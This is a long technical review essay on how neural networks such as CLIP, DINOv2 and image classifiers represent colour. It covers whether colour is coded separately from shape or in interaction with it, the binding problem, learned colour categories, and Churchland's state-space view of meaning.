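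But a large interaction term could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the six colours are equally far apart, as are the six shapes, and the colour and shape parts are equally large and at right angles to each other. The table shows the cosine similarities between pairs of vectors with no interaction term, and with one as large as each of the other two parts.

| The two vectors share | No interaction | Large interaction |
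|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Shape only | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Neither | −0.20 | −0.12 |

In the last column, a third of the variation comes from the interaction, yet vectors with a shared feature are still clearly more similar than the rest. The size of the similarities is more revealing than the grouping. For vectors of equal length, a purely additive code requires that

(similarity for same colour) + (similarity for same shape) − (similarity for neither) = 1

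In the example, the terms sum to 1 (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20) without interaction, but to only 0.52 with the large interaction. Anyone with the 36 vectors could do this check, and it would test independence better than the separation between groups does.

### A warped ring of hues and errors in search

Savietto and colleagues also made vectors for 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV colour wheel, a standard arrangement of hues based on pixel values. The vectors form a closed but uneven ring, with the greens bunched together. Vectors become less similar as their hues move apart, up to about 90 degrees on the wheel. Beyond that, the similarity rises again in places. The arrangement is nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their tables of similarities.

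The researchers link the bunching to colour names, since English calls all those hues "green", but they leave open whether the language model causes it. The HSV wheel may also contribute, because it spaces hues by pixel values rather than by how different they look to people, and has a wide stretch of greens that look alike. All 100 hues appeared on a square, which is a bigger limitation for testing whether objects share a colour code. Repeating the experiment with stars or cars and comparing the rings would come close to Taylor and Xu's test of colour spaces.

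The overlap between vectors also predicted mistakes. Savietto and colleagues showed the models pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was among them. The models were less accurate when another shape in the picture had a vector closer to that of the purple heart. When pictures were grouped by the similarity of the closest such vector, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 with the purple heart present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 with it absent. When it was absent, the models tended to report a purple heart that wasn't there.

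Averaging within groups makes such correlations look stronger than they would be for single pictures. It is also unclear whether overlapping vectors cause the errors. Similarity depends mainly on shared features, so it largely reflects whether the picture contains another purple shape or another heart. A model that confused objects of the same colour or shape for any reason would show the same correlation.

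A second task provides better evidence that the finer arrangement of colours matters. The models picked which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a given colour. Similarity between colour vectors correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around the colour wheel. But the two measures predicted which square a model would choose about equally well, at roughly 70% each.

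### Red wine and red tomatoes

Some earlier work in computer vision assumed the opposite, that a detector for an attribute has to be adapted to the object. In *From Red Wine to Red Tomato*, Misra, Gupta and Hebert (2017) argued that a classifier for red in red wine is very different from one for red in red tomatoes. They trained linear classifiers for single attributes and single objects on the late activations of VGG-M, then trained a small network that takes the weights of two of these classifiers, such as "large" and "elephant", and produces weights for a "large elephant" classifier.

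Misra and colleagues tested it on MIT-States, a collection of photographs with 115 attributes and 245 objects, using 700 combinations absent from the training pictures. The network's combined classifiers chose the right combination 13.1% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities from the two separate classifiers, which ignores context, was right 9.8% of the time, and guessing would be right 0.14% of the time. Unlike the multiplication method, the combining network had been trained on labelled combinations, so some of the improvement may come from that additional training. A version trained on the same combinations, but with word vectors instead of classifier weights, was right 11.2% of the time.

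These results provide little evidence about red in particular. None of the 15 attributes that improved most is a colour. They include "huge", "molten" and "mashed", and a huge snake is huge by a different standard from a huge tower. The wine and tomato example also involves two different shades, since red wine is usually darker and more purple than a tomato. A network could represent every shade the same way in wine and tomatoes and still need a different classifier for each of the two, because people use the word "red" for different shades. Taylor and Xu's recoloured objects avoid this problem.

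### Do attribute and object vectors add up?

In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) used MIT-States to test CLIP, DINOv2 and several other networks without training a combining network. They computed one vector for each attribute and one for each object by averaging the networks' final outputs, much as Savietto and colleagues averaged patch vectors. One of their methods adds an attribute's vector to an object's vector and compares a picture with the sum. The other compares the picture with each vector separately and adds the two scores.

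Separate scoring did better on new combinations. Choosing from all 28,175 possible combinations, it was right for 12.0% of pictures in a large CLIP model, compared with 8.6% for the summed vectors. In DINOv2 the figures were 9.3% and 6.3%. Vaish and colleagues conclude that there is no need to construct a vector for each combination. But both methods treat attributes and objects as independent, and differ mainly in how they scale the two parts. The study therefore shows that a single vector per attribute is useful across many objects, but it does not rule out that adapting the vector to the object would work better.

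The most relevant results for colour come from Clothing16K, a collection of clothing photographs labelled by colour and type of garment. Scoring colour and garment separately identified 95.4% of new combinations in the large CLIP model, so one vector for red works well across dresses, shirts and shoes. In DINOv2, which learns without captions, the same method identified 43.5%. Training on captions that contain colour words may help make a colour vector reusable, though the two networks differ in other ways.

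The approach did worse on UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe pictures in which material and type are closely linked. In CLIP, the summed vectors beat separate scoring there by 29.5% to 18.0%. Vaish and colleagues attribute this to how little the pictures vary. When they rescaled the networks' outputs to spread the pictures out and used a slightly different average, separate scoring caught up at 36.8%. But rescaling also changes the relative importance of directions, so the low variation may not be the only cause.

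Adding vectors works best if changing one property leaves the others unchanged. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* measured the angles between the directions for different properties. The average cosine was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained networks (about 83 to 85 degrees) and 0.32 in an untrained network (about 71 degrees). Moving along a colour direction in a trained network should therefore have little effect on a readout for shape or size.

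### What a sum leaves out

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) gave CLIP rendered scenes with two objects, each defined by properties such as colour and shape, and measured how much of the variation in its outputs a sum of vectors could explain. A sum of one vector for each property explained 71%. A sum of one vector for each whole object explained 84%, and the extra 13 percentage points come from particular combinations of properties. Both sums could use different vectors for different positions in the scene. With the same vectors for every position, the property vectors explained only 30% and the object vectors 75%.

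Even a small interaction term can contain a lot of information. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the property vectors from CLIP's outputs and trained new readouts on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for single properties, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. The split into terms predicts this result. The interaction terms for red average out to zero over all shapes, so a linear readout for red has nothing to detect. A readout for red squares can still work because each combination leaves its own remainder.

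The result agrees with *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), which found that CLIP's picture vectors contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. But training isn't necessary for this. In an untrained network, subtracting the property vectors lowered accuracy for whole objects only from 71% to 66%.

An interaction doesn't have to be different for every combination in an arbitrary way. In the simplest case that Uselis and colleagues considered, the vector for one object is

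*v*(*c*, *o*) = *u*(*c*) + *u*(*o*) + *p*(*c*) × *q*(*o*)

where the last term multiplies a vector for the colour and a vector for the shape, number by number. For example, suppose *p* is (1, 2) for red and (−1, −2) for blue, and *q* is (1, 1) for squares and (−1, −1) for circles. The last term is then (1, 2) for a red square and (−1, −2) for a red circle. Its average for red is zero, so it is pure interaction, but anyone who knows the four vectors can predict it for a combination they have never seen.

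Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, and these networks followed a rule of this kind, with products that extended across both objects. The networks could also recognise new combinations once training had included enough others. CLIP did not follow such a rule. When the researchers trained a small network to predict CLIP's picture vectors from a list of the properties, the predictions identified fewer than 20% of new objects, although they usually got single properties right. CLIP's vectors therefore have a large shared part for each property and an interaction that is hard to predict from the properties.

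### Colour in image generators

Image generators also contain directions that change colour across many objects. Most generators first compress pictures with an autoencoder, a network trained to turn a picture into a small grid of numbers, called latents, and to reconstruct the picture from them. Each grid cell holds one number per channel. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the autoencoders of five generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. These autoencoders have between 4 and 32 channels.

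Santamaria and colleagues encoded ordinary photographs, added the same number to one channel in every cell, and decoded the result. This shifted the colour of the whole picture without changing its content. A single channel usually mixed several colours, and different channels could have similar effects. They measured how each channel changed the colour of seven reference objects, and used this to find combinations of channels that separately controlled brightness and two opponent axes, roughly red–green and blue–yellow. All five autoencoders had this structure.

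Colour could be changed separately from spatial content only when the change was small. As the researchers increased the number they added, the colour kept shifting, but beyond a certain size edges and textures changed too. They measured this by comparing the contrast and structure of greyscale versions of the pictures, so that the intended colour change wouldn't count as damage. Structure stayed almost the same at first and then deteriorated. Each channel therefore carries both colour and spatial information, and a direction that changes only colour over a small step can also change shape over a larger one.

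Santamaria and colleagues used the colour directions to make generators produce objects in exact colours. On a test with fine-grained colour codes, the generator FLUX's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 81.2%. But no fixed step along the directions worked for every starting colour, so they trained a small network to choose the step based on the object's current colour and the target colour. Large steps still sometimes distorted the object.

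A shared colour code is less surprising in an autoencoder than in a classifier, because an autoencoder has to reproduce the colour of every region, whatever the object, and doesn't have to label anything. In this respect, its latents are more like a classifier's early layers than its late ones.

### How strong is the conflict with interactive coding?

Savietto and colleagues found that one vector per colour works across objects, while Taylor and Xu found that late layers of classifiers arrange colours differently for different objects. Training could explain the difference. Taylor and Xu's classifiers learned only to name objects, while vision-language models also learn to answer questions about colour, which favours a code for red that works for any object. The choice of layers may also matter. Steering changed vectors for small patches, and a patch in the middle of a petal may contain little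 information about the flower's outline, whereas the late layers of a classifier represent the whole picture at once.

The tests also set different standards. A swap to blue succeeds if the model outputs "blue", even if the new activations match a slightly different shade or include traces of red. Sun's maps had to reproduce the effect of a hue change on a network's output, and they did poorly in late layers, even in DINOv2.

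The two findings could both be true even within one network. When many colour shifts of equal length have an average cosine of *s* with one another, each has a cosine of about √*s* with their average. For Aubry and Russell's chairs in AlexNet, *s* was about 0.5, so each shift would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the average, which is an angle of 45 degrees. An averaged colour vector would therefore cover about 71% of the length of the change needed for any one chair, even though half of the variation that colour produces would come from the interaction.

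This might be enough to change a colour word, particularly with only six colours to tell apart, but the arrangement of colours could still vary between objects. The steering results rule out a code like the one with sixteen units, in which red squares and red circles have nothing in common, but are compatible with a code in which red has a large shared part and another part that changes with the object. CLIP has this kind of code, and is the only model here for which both parts have been measured.

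## Why would a network combine colour with shape?

Representing red the same way for every object would be simpler and would extend immediately to new combinations of colour and shape. One possible reason to mix the two anyway, familiar from neuroscience, is that pictures can contain more than one object.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a whole picture with one vector, and this vector is a sum of separate parts for colours and shapes. A red square and a blue circle give

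*u*(red) + *u*(square) + *u*(blue) + *u*(circle)

If a network represented a picture by adding up separate activations for each colour and shape, a red square and a blue circle would give the same sum as a blue square and a red circle. No later layer could then tell the two pictures apart. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, where binding means keeping track of which colour belongs to which object.

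If each object also contributes an interaction term, subtracting the second picture's vector from the first leaves

*i*(red, square) + *i*(blue, circle) − *i*(blue, square) − *i*(red, circle)

and the pictures have different representations whenever this isn't zero. In the four-unit layer for warm and curved shapes, for example, a red tomato and a green car add up to (2, 0, 1, 1), while a green apple and a red car add up to (0, 2, 1, 1). The whole difference lies in the two units that respond to colour and shape together.

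A network can also avoid the tie without any interaction between colour and shape, by using different vectors for different places. If red on the left and red on the right have separate vectors, a red square on the left with a blue circle on the right no longer has the same sum as a blue square on the left with a red circle on the right. However, a linear readout of this code can't detect red squares in both places. Among these two pictures and their mirror images, the two with a red square add up to the same total as the two with a blue square. Their readout scores therefore also have equal totals, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. A readout that multiplies activations can detect a red square in either place by multiplying "red on the left" by "square on the left", doing the same for the right, and adding the two products.

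### Avoiding one unit per combination

The most obvious way to create an interaction is to give every combination its own unit, as in Thorpe's sixteen-unit code. But the number of units needed multiplies with each new property. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 units, adding ten textures raises this to 1,000, and adding ten sizes raises it to 10,000.

Giving every combination of colour and shape its own unit would take too many units, so many neuroscientists preferred a solution based on timing. When a red square appears with a blue circle, the units for red and square fire together, and those for blue and circle fire together at another moment. A standard image classifier can't use timing like this because it computes each activation only once per picture. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, replied that representing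 combinations takes too many units only if each combination has a unit to itself. Their example has three colours and three shapes, with one unit for each. There are 18 ways to show two objects that differ in both colour and shape. These form nine pairs, and the six units respond identically to both members of a pair. Adding one unit that responds to red circles, green squares and blue triangles is enough to distinguish the members of every pair. For instance, it is on for a red circle with a green square and off for a red square with a green circle.

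With four colours and four shapes, no single on/off unit can distinguish every pair of objects from the same pair with their colours swapped, but a graded unit can. If the colours and the shapes are each numbered from 1 to 4, each object can add the product of its two numbers to the unit's activation. For example, if red and square are 1 and blue and circle are 2, a red square with a blue circle gives 1 + 4 = 5, and a blue square with a red circle gives 2 + 2 = 4. Swapping the colours changes the activation by the difference in colour number times the difference in shape number, which is never zero when the two objects differ in both colour and shape. As the numbers of colours and shapes grow, these changes become small compared with the unit's range, and a little noise could hide them. O'Reilly and Busby expect realistic networks to have many partly redundant units instead of one precise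 one.

They also trained a network to bind objects to places, rather than colours to shapes. It answered questions about two objects on a 4 × 4 grid, such as which one was in a given square. Its 200 intermediate units had to cover 62,400 arrangements. For familiar objects in new places, it was roughly 95% correct after training on about a quarter of the arrangements, and roughly 80% correct after training on about a tenth. For objects it had never seen, its error rate stayed at about 15% however much it trained. So a network can learn binding without a unit for each combination, and much of what it learns carries over to new cases.

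### Can CLIP bind colours to objects?

CLIP turns each picture into a single vector, so the binding problem applies to it directly. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, present a proof that no model of this kind can both recognise objects properly and bind attributes to them. CLIP gives every picture and every text a vector of length 1, and scores a caption by the cosine of the angle between the two. For a red car and a black ball, the proof runs roughly as follows:

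1. The vector for a picture of a car and a ball should be as close as possible to the vectors for each of them and far from those for all other objects. If the vectors for all objects roughly cancel out, the best choice is the sum of the car and ball vectors, rescaled to length 1.
2. Making the car red should change its vector only slightly, because a red car has to stay closer to a black car than to a ball. Kang and colleagues assume that the change points along the vector for the word "red".
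3. They choose objects that are equally related to each colour, so red shifts the car and the ball by the same amount, and so does black.
4. The picture's vector is then proportional to car + ball + red + black, which is also what a black car and a red ball would give.

The second and third steps together assume independent coding, meaning that red adds the same vector to cars and balls. The result then follows from the simple sum above. Kang and colleagues argue that it still holds when the colour vectors are randomly disturbed, but an interaction between colour and shape would be systematic, so this doesn't rule one out. The first step also assumes more than recognition requires. Their condition for recognising objects is only that the car and the ball score higher than anything absent from the picture, which many vectors other than the rescaled sum would satisfy.

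Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch that compare vectors by cosine, as CLIP does, and these still learned to recognise new combinations. With 400 possible objects, this took training on about half of them, and with 2,500 or more it took about 30%. The results show that cosine matching alone doesn't prevent binding, and they are good evidence that binding isn't impossible in general. They don't strictly refute the proof, because nothing made the networks satisfy all its conditions.

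CLIP itself did badly in tests of matching pictures to captions. In one test by Kang and colleagues on coloured shapes, two versions of CLIP were right 20% and 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports similar results on three sets of artificial scenes with two objects. CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, and was right 50% to 58% of the time.

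Yet linear readouts trained on CLIP's picture vectors alone identified the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, with 96% accuracy on one of these sets. This is far above the 66% reached by an image network trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. That network is a better baseline than the paper's 12% for guessing among eight colours, because a readout that detected which two colours were present, but not which belonged to the cube, would already be right about half the time. In a harder test, readouts had to find a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and their accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects in the picture.

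The same study then trained one linear map to adjust CLIP's text vectors before matching, leaving CLIP unchanged. On the set where readouts reached 96%, the share of correct captions rose from 58% to 95%. Swapped pictures of these scenes therefore can't end up at the same point, which was Kang and colleagues' reason for arguing that no re-projection of CLIP's vectors could help. On photographs the improvement was much smaller, from 63% to 69% in a test of attributes, so poor matching may not be the only problem there.

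The study suggests that CLIP never learned to match which colour goes with which object in a caption to the same pairings in a picture, because its training didn't require it. During training, CLIP has to pick out a picture's caption from the captions of other pictures, which hardly ever contain the same words with the colours swapped. A list of the objects and colours present is usually enough to find the right caption.

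If this is right, binding is also a weaker explanation for the interaction in CLIP's picture vectors, because CLIP's training did little to encourage it. Training an object classifier encourages binding even less, since the classifier only has to name the main object. Representing whether the red belongs to the fruit or to the tablecloth may help a little, but the task doesn't require distinguishing a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Untrained networks also have some interaction between colour and shape, so part of the interaction in trained networks may come from passing sums through ReLU and similar operations.

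### Binding across patches

Besides its patch vectors, a vision transformer often computes a summary vector for the whole picture. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much binding information each kind of vector contains, defined as how many bits of uncertainty it removes about which objects are present. For example, if a picture is equally likely to show a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle, the uncertainty is one bit. A plain sum of the colours and shapes is the same for both pictures, so it removes none of that uncertainty.

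Their main test used pictures of 18 coloured shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. The uncertainty was 39.9 bits, and a complete list of the colours and shapes present would remove only 7.0 of them. They trained several readouts on DINOv2-Large:

| Activations | Readout | Bits recovered | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 5.7 | 14% |
| Summary vector | Multiplies pairs of activations | 17.9 | 45% |
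| Summary vector | Deep network | 19.4 | 49% |
| All patch vectors | Selects patches, then multiplies | 36.8 | 92% |

The linear readout recovered less information than a list of colours and shapes would provide, so it may have found hardly any binding. The readout that multiplies activations recovered much more. A simpler version multiplied a colour score by a shape score, using the same colour score for every red object, and still recovered 15.5 bits. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the summary vector encodes objects as combinations of colour and shape.

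But the readout does the multiplying, so the result doesn't show that the network multiplies anything. If the network only added vectors together, with separate vectors for each place, a multiplying readout could still detect red squares in the sum and a linear one still couldn't. The summary vector may therefore link colours to shapes mainly through their positions.

Patch vectors make it much easier to bind a colour to its shape. Each one covers a small area, so a readout can select the patch that contains the circle and read its colour there. The readout selected the right object with high accuracy. Red could be the same vector in every patch without causing confusion, so a network that keeps its patches separate doesn't need an interaction between colour and shape to bind them. A readout shows what information is available, but the network may not use all of it.

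An object usually covers several patches, so the network also has to represent which patches belong together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained readouts to decide whether two patches of a photograph show the same object. In DINOv2-Large, the best readout was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". A transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2%, CLIP 82.9%, and the reconstruction model MAE 76.3%.

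Li and colleagues tested whether the readout relied on appearance by making a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the readout grouped patches with similar surfaces. By the middle layers, it increasingly distinguished individual objects, even the two identical cars, so it can't have relied on colour or shape. In late layers, it grouped all the red cars together again, apparently because they belonged to the same class. This is only one picture, but in most of the other models the readouts were also most accurate before the last layer.

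Li and colleagues describe each patch vector as the sum of a part for features such as colour and a part that marks which object the patch belongs to. When they shuffled the second part among the patches of a picture, a standard score for dividing photographs into labelled regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, so the second part contains useful information. If this split is accurate, which they assume but don't prove, the network binds colour to an object by adding a marker and can leave its representation of red unchanged.

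The location of the same-object signal also counts against binding as the main reason for interactive coding. In Sun's tests, colour seemed to depend most on the object in the late layers of transformers, where the same-object signal fades. If the interaction served to keep objects apart, this dependence and the signal should grow together. The comparison is loose, though, because telling which patches belong together isn't quite the same as linking colours to shapes.

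### Does colour help to recognise objects?

Colour may instead mix with shape because it identifies some objects better than others. Yellow separates a lemon from a lime, but it hardly helps to recognise a car. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained convolutional classifiers on normally coloured images and tested them on similar images in the original colours, in greyscale and with the red, green and blue channels swapped, which turns a red strawberry blue. Across six datasets, accuracy was highest with the original colours, lower in greyscale and lowest with swapped channels. A wrong colour therefore counted against the right answer, which fits Flachot and Gegenfurtner's results with shifted hues.

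Classifiers trained from scratch lost much more accuracy on greyscale pictures of 200 bird species than on greyscale pictures of 37 cat and dog breeds. Classifiers first trained on ImageNet depended less on colour, and random colour changes during training reduced the dependence further, without improving accuracy on ordinary pictures. Singh and colleagues didn't compare individual classes, and left open whether networks, like people, rely on colour more for natural objects than for manufactured ones.

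More recent networks lose less accuracy without colour. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed colour, texture or shape from photographs of 16 broad categories and measured how much of their original accuracy networks and people kept. In greyscale, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92.4%, the same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 94.8%, a vision transformer kept 97.7%, CLIP kept 98.4% and people kept 99.9%.

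This was an easy test, because most of the photographs were ones a ResNet-50 had recognised most confidently, and recognising broad categories such as aeroplanes and knives requires little colour. On ImageNet's finer categories, the older VGG-M kept only about 67% of its accuracy in greyscale, going by the error rates Rafegas and colleagues reported. The two figures probably differ because of the categories as well as the age of the networks.

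Burgert and colleagues also compared ImageNet classes individually. Recognition relied more on local shape than on colour for 94.2% of them, and more on texture than on colour for 77.6%. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) disputes their ranking of shape above texture. After adjusting for how much each way of altering the pictures blurs the differences between categories, it finds convolutional networks more sensitive to losing texture than to losing shape, but it leaves colour out of the comparison.

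The classes that stood out for relying on colour include sunglasses, tank suits, ladles, coffeepots, chains and gongs, but no fruit. Four of these six are usually metal, so colour may help to distinguish brass or copper from steel. ImageNet also has two nearly identical classes for sunglasses and two for women's swimsuits, and almost any change to a picture could switch the network's answer from one to the other. A large loss of accuracy in greyscale therefore doesn't always mean that an object has a typical colour.

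Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour from ordinary photographs did little harm to accuracy, but removing shape and texture and leaving only colour almost eliminated it. Colour therefore helps mainly as an addition to other evidence. It can matter much more in other kinds of images. Converting images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections they tested.

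A network can add up evidence from colour and shape without an interaction between them. The last layer of a classifier has separate weights for each object name, so yellow can have a large weight for "lemon" and zero weight for "car" while remaining the same vector in both objects. An interaction is necessary only when a name applies to, say, red circles and green triangles but not red triangles or green circles, and few everyday categories are like this.

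Classification could still encourage an interaction between colour and shape less directly. Cars of all colours share a name, so similar late representations for them help a classifier, but it must separate lemons from limes. A change from green to yellow would then move a fruit's representation a long way and a car's only slightly. Comparing these shifts for fruit and vehicles would test this idea. The idea can't fully explain Taylor and Xu's results, though, because their measure doesn't change when an object's colour space shrinks proportionally. They found that the arrangement of colours itself changed, even in a network trained on pictures without typical colours.

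### Does the training objective matter?

What a network learns to do could also affect which colours it represents. For *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi used small photographs in which people had labelled both the colour of the main object and the colour of the background. They trained one linear readout for each, with eleven colour names, on the final vectors of eleven vision transformers. They then subtracted the accuracy for backgrounds from the accuracy for objects:

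| Training | Examples | Advantage of object colour |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures to text | CLIP, SigLIP | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Naming objects, or matching altered views of a picture without labels | ImageNet transformers, DINOv2 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Filling in missing parts | MAE | 0.00 to 0.02 |

The models trained with text were the best at object colour, and the MAE models were the best at background colour. This makes sense because captions are more likely to mention a red car than a grey road, while a network that reconstructs pictures needs the colour of the road as much as that of the car. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that MAE was the worst at representing which patches belong to the same object.

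Training may not be the only cause. The models also differed in training data, size and patch size, and Igali and Shamoi report only an association. They also took different kinds of vector from different models. For MAE they averaged all the patch vectors, which gives a large background a lot of influence, whereas for the ImageNet transformers they used a summary vector that the network had learned to use for naming the object. Averaging patches in every model would show how much of the gap comes from this choice. They averaged patches this way in a separate analysis of plain colours, but not for the photographs.

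More importantly, the experiment measures which parts of a picture a network keeps the colour of, not whether it represents red differently in different objects. A model could ignore the background and still represent red the same way in cars, cups and strawberries, and an MAE model could keep every colour in the picture and represent each one differently on different surfaces.

Uselis and colleagues provide more direct evidence linking training to interaction. They trained about 500 networks from scratch, with different settings and numbers of possible objects, to match a scene both to single properties, such as red, and to whole objects, such as a red square. The better a network recognised new combinations, the more accurately its representations could be predicted by multiplying the vectors for the properties. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if training that rewards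 binding produces a systematic interaction.

CLIP was trained with the same kind of objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart, but its vectors don't follow the multiplication rule. Its training captions came from the web, and matching them to images seldom requires working out whether the square is red or blue when an image contains both colours and two shapes. The choice of training examples may therefore matter as much as the objective.

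## Can a colour be identified by its similarities to other colours?

Red may also be defined by its similarities to other colours. Some networks learn a human-like arrangement of colours, even though nothing in their training specifies which colours are similar. This supports only the weak form of the claim that similarities define red. The strong form, that the similarities alone can identify red, depends on whether the arrangement is irregular enough that no other colour has the same pattern of similarities.

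### Learning to name surface colours

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to identify the colour of an object's surface under changing light. They rendered 2,115 three-dimensional shapes, each floating in a simple room, under 279 natural light sources. The shapes had the colours of 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard paint samples arranged by hue, lightness and colourfulness in steps that look roughly equal to people. The networks received the responses of the three types of cone cell in the human eye instead of red, green and blue pixel values.

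The networks had to pick the right chip out of 1,600. The light often changed an object's colour by more than the difference between neighbouring chips, so the networks had to compensate for the lighting. Training penalised them equally for confusing neighbouring chips and for confusing red with green, so the training signal contained no information about which colours are similar.

The main network, DeepCC, had five layers before its output. For each layer, Flachot and colleagues averaged the activations for each of 330 chips, measured the difference between each pair of averages, and found the three dimensions that best reproduced those differences. They rotated this layout to fit the Munsell arrangement as closely as possible. The fit explained 63% of the variation in the first layer and 91% in the fourth. In the fourth layer, the dimensions ran from yellow to blue, from red to green and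 from dark to light. In copies of the network with random weights, the fit got worse with depth.

The cone responses already fit the Munsell arrangement at 66%, so the first layer had not made the colour representation more human-like. Training accounts for the rise from about 66% to 91%.

A human-like arrangement isn't necessary for the task, however. DeepCC typically picked the exact chip 75% of the time, while four other architectures, including VGG-11 and ResNet-50, did so 85% to 100% of the time. Yet the best fit to the human arrangement in any of their layers was 53%, lower than for the cone responses they took as input, so these networks had lost some of that arrangement. Flachot and colleagues attribute the difference in fit mainly to architecture, because a small ResNet with random weights also fit poorly.

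The comparison uses only the three strongest dimensions of each layer. In the last layer of the small ResNet, these accounted for only 54% of the differences between chips, so a Munsell-like arrangement could still exist among the weaker dimensions. The low scores show only that hue, lightness and colourfulness don't dominate these layers.

### Colour categories in an object classifier

People also divide colours into categories, so a step from green to blue seems larger than an equal step within green. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) looked for similar categories in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They replaced its last layer with a new one and trained only that layer to sort pictures of coloured words into a few classes, each defined by a narrow band of hues. Then they tested the network on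 every hue, including those between the bands.

Suppose two bands are centred on 0 and 60 degrees of the hue circle. If the network represents hue smoothly, the border between them should fall near 30 degrees, and moving both bands by 10 degrees should move the border to 40. If the representation changes abruptly at 35 degrees, the border should stay there when the bands move. De Vries and colleagues repeated the test with four to nine bands in many positions and found about seven places where borders tended to stay as the bands moved.

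The borders weren't completely fixed. The researchers compared the borders' movement to two simulations, one with fixed categories and one with borders that follow the bands. The observed distribution of movements overlapped by 74% with the fixed-category simulation and by 48% with the other, and differed significantly from both. This network's representation of hue is therefore partly categorical and partly smooth.

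A second test used the idea that colours within a category should be easier to group than colours on either side of a border. A search procedure started with random sets of seven borders, kept the sets that let the network learn the groups fastest, and recombined them. In 12 runs, it found nearly the same borders as the first test, except between green and turquoise, where that test had found no sharp border either.

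To compare the network with people, de Vries and colleagues had ten people match a colour in the centre of a screen to one of seven coloured discs. The discs' hues changed from trial to trial, but across more than 12,000 data points the borders between colour categories again tended to stay in place. People and the network both had narrow categories between red and yellow and the widest one around green. The network can't have taken these widths directly from its input, because the test spaced hues by pixel values.

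The categories depend on both the training pictures and the task. When de Vries and colleagues trained a network on the same photographs with each one's hues shifted at random, the clear borders disappeared. A network trained to distinguish natural from man-made scenes had some fixed borders, but they didn't divide the hues as people do. An untrained network had noisy borders with a slight tendency to stay in place. The distribution of colours in ImageNet may explain part of the result, because grouping its pixels by colour gave some of the same categories.

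The colour categories also affected how the network generalised about objects. De Vries and colleagues trained a new last layer on 14 kinds of simple drawing, each filled with colours from its own narrow band of hues, with two bands in each category. Accuracy stayed high when they changed a drawing's hue within its category, and usually dropped sharply once the hue crossed into another category. The network apparently relied on shape to distinguish the two kinds of drawing that shared a category.

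### Churchland's state spaces

In 1989 Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of a pattern of activity comes from its position in a network's state space, the space of all its possible activations. Defining red by its similarities to other colours is one case of this view. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list among its advantages that it explains why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster when a related word accompanies it.

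Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If meaning is position in a state space, two people or networks share a concept only if they have it in the same position in the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
3. Different brains and networks have different units, so we can match their dimensions only by what the dimensions mean, such as redness or brightness.
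4. But this presupposes that we can already tell when two things have the same meaning, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

They also objected that the proposal makes meaning holistic, so that what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb" and everything else. They argued that this would make communication and language learning impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell accept that meaning depends on relations, but deny that comparing two networks requires matching their dimensions. They correlate the distances between patterns in one network with the corresponding distances in the other. With *m* inputs, each network has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The correlation stays the same if either space is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly enlarged, and the networks can have different numbers of units. Taylor and Xu later used a similar method to compare the colour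 spaces of objects.

To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks with three intermediate units to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The inputs were measurements of light at 12 wavelengths, in four formats that they compare to the senses of different species:

- 12 decimal numbers.
- The same numbers in binary, as 96 zeros and ones.
- A "Gaussian" format, in which five overlapping units represent each number.
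- The three digits of the sample's position in the list, which was sorted by colour.

They trained five networks on each format. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same format but different random starting weights. They were above 0.8 between the decimal, binary and Gaussian formats, and somewhat lower between these formats and the list positions. A second set of experiments varied the number of intermediate units, and the networks still reached similar arrangements.

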